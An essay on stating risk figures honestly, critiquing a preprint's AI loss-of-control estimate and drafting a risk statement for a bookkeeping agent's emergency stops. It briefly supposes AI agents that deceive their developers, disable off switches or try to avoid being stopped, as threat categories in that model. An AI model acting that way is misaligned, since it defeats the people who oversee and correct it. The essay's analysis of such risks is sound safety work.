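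Many writers who state a probability leave out which people it applies to or over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* calls "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" a poor statement because it specifies neither. Of the 198 patient decision aids surveyed in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, 143 named the group of people, but only 68 named the period.

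The loss of trust that organisations often fear from admitting uncertainty seems to be small, and it depends on the wording. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that a vague sentence such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" may cause more distrust than a numerical range. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* concludes that people may trust the number slightly less without trusting its source any less, which is a reasonable response to an uncertain number.

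A more troubling finding is that people may respond better to a narrow range than to a wide one, which rewards anyone who understates the uncertainty. All of this research concerns health, so it may not apply exactly to a promise about software.

### A narrow interval made of guesses

An interval is useful only if it reflects the real uncertainty. A preprint posted in June 2026 puts the probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. That interval looks very narrow for an event that has never happened.

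The model covers six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers or one that disables its off switch. For each threat, the researchers multiplied a starting probability by the chance that every barrier against it fails, then added the six results. For deception, the calculation is 20 percent × 60 percent × 50 percent × 45 percent, or 2.7 percent. To represent uncertainty, they gave every input a low, middle and high value and drew 1,000 random sets of inputs from those ranges. The interval contains the middle 90 percent of the totals.

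Many of the inputs are guesses. For example, the model uses a failure rate of 50 to 70 percent for redundant kill switches, a range the researchers say they inferred because no source stated it directly.

The interval is narrow largely because the computer drew each input separately, so a high draw for one barrier was usually offset by a low draw for another. Errors in guesses are less likely to cancel out, because someone who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about the rest. The model gives 4.3 percent with every input at the bottom of its range and 30 percent with every input at the top. In the researchers' own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together gave results as low as 8.2 percent and as high as 17.9 percent, both well outside the interval.

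The researchers acknowledge that their inputs are subjective and that they treated the barriers as independent, yet they describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under those assumptions. The interval shows how much the answer varies when the guesses vary independently, but it is very little help in judging how far the answer may be from the truth.

### Is it better to publish no number?

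These examples are a fair argument for giving no figure at all. A figure looks like a measurement even when somebody made it up, and people repeat it without its caveats. It can also distract the experts who should be checking it. Lewis and colleagues found that because the reactor study seemed to suggest that the risks were acceptable, reviewers put effort into arguing about nuclear power that could have gone into the calculations. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that where a catastrophe is possible, abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates.

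Outsiders can check a published number. Feynman could compare NASA management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of shuttle failure with the flight record, which he could hardly have done with a claim that the shuttle was "very safe". People can also compare a number with the limits used in other industries, as *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* does.

The calculation behind a number can be useful even when the total is unreliable. The reactor study had concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the priorities of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't reflect this. Ten weeks after the NRC disowned the summary, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an official NRC history, the accident made the study relevant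 again.

The case for publishing the figure seems stronger to me, provided that the firm also publishes how it got it, because clients who aren't given a figure will supply their own. But where the firm has no evidence for a number, it should leave the number out and say so. Lewis and colleagues recommended that in such cases analysts state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

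### A model statement

The bookkeeping firm could tell its clients the following. The figures are the invented ones from earlier examples.

> Our bookkeeping agent sometimes goes wrong and has to be stopped. In up to 10 of every 1,000 such emergencies, it could still be doing harm ten minutes after it first went wrong. The true number may be lower, but our tests can't show that. We expect no more than two emergencies a year, so the chance that we fail to stop the agent in time at least once in a year is up to 20 in 1,000. We ran 300 full drills with our staff on the current version of the agent, and stopped it in time in every one. If we failed more often than 10 times in 1,000, we would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 300. We assume that real emergencies are like our drills. Our figures do not cover an agent that tries to avoid being stopped, and we do not know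 how likely that is. They also leave out any harm done in the first ten minutes. This statement expires on 31 May 2027, or as soon as the agent's model, tools or permissions change. The same agent works at 500 firms. If all of them are like us, an average of up to 10 emergency stops a year could fail across those firms. A shared flaw could make many fail on the same day.

The event is that an agent is still doing harm after ten minutes. Stating this in advance stops the firm from redefining failure later, as NASA did with the shuttle's main engines. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

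The statement gives the risk per emergency and per year, each as a number out of 1,000, so that readers can easily compare the two.

"As many as 10" states the upper confidence bound in ordinary language. "Fewer than 10" would be equally accurate but might mislead. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* warns that people tend to infer extreme values from phrases such as "more than X", so some readers might take "fewer than 10" to mean almost none. The sentence about the 300 drills explains the 95 percent confidence level in plain words.

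The evidence cited for the figure has to concern the same event as the figure. To defend their method, the reactor study's staff cited 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed within a factor of four, but didn't mention that the cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches. The firm would be doing much the same if it supported its figure for failing to halt an agent by citing a million successful tests of the stop command alone.

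The assumption about drills and the exclusion of resistance belong beside the number, just as "early" belonged beside "fatalities", even though a marketing department would most like to move them to a footnote. A firm that has run adversarial trials could replace "we do not know" with the results.

The expiry date guards against a habit Feynman saw throughout the shuttle programme, in which officials accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it. On one flight, hot gas eroded a rubber booster seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. A firm could likewise treat a halt that took nine and a half minutes as proof that its system works. With an expiry date, the firm needs new drills to renew the claim.

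The fleet total is for regulators and the public, who face the failures of all 500 copies. The reactor summary put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. For the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, the same multiplication would have given about 1 in 20 per year, but the summary called it invalid because later designs would probably be safer. That objection had some merit, but it doesn't apply to 500 copies of the same agent. The firm may have to ask its supplier how many copies are running, and it can't complete the statement if the supplier won't answer.

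Before publishing the statement, the firm should ask a few clients to explain it in their own words. If several think the agent goes wrong 10 times in 1,000 tasks, the wording needs more work, even if it is accurate.
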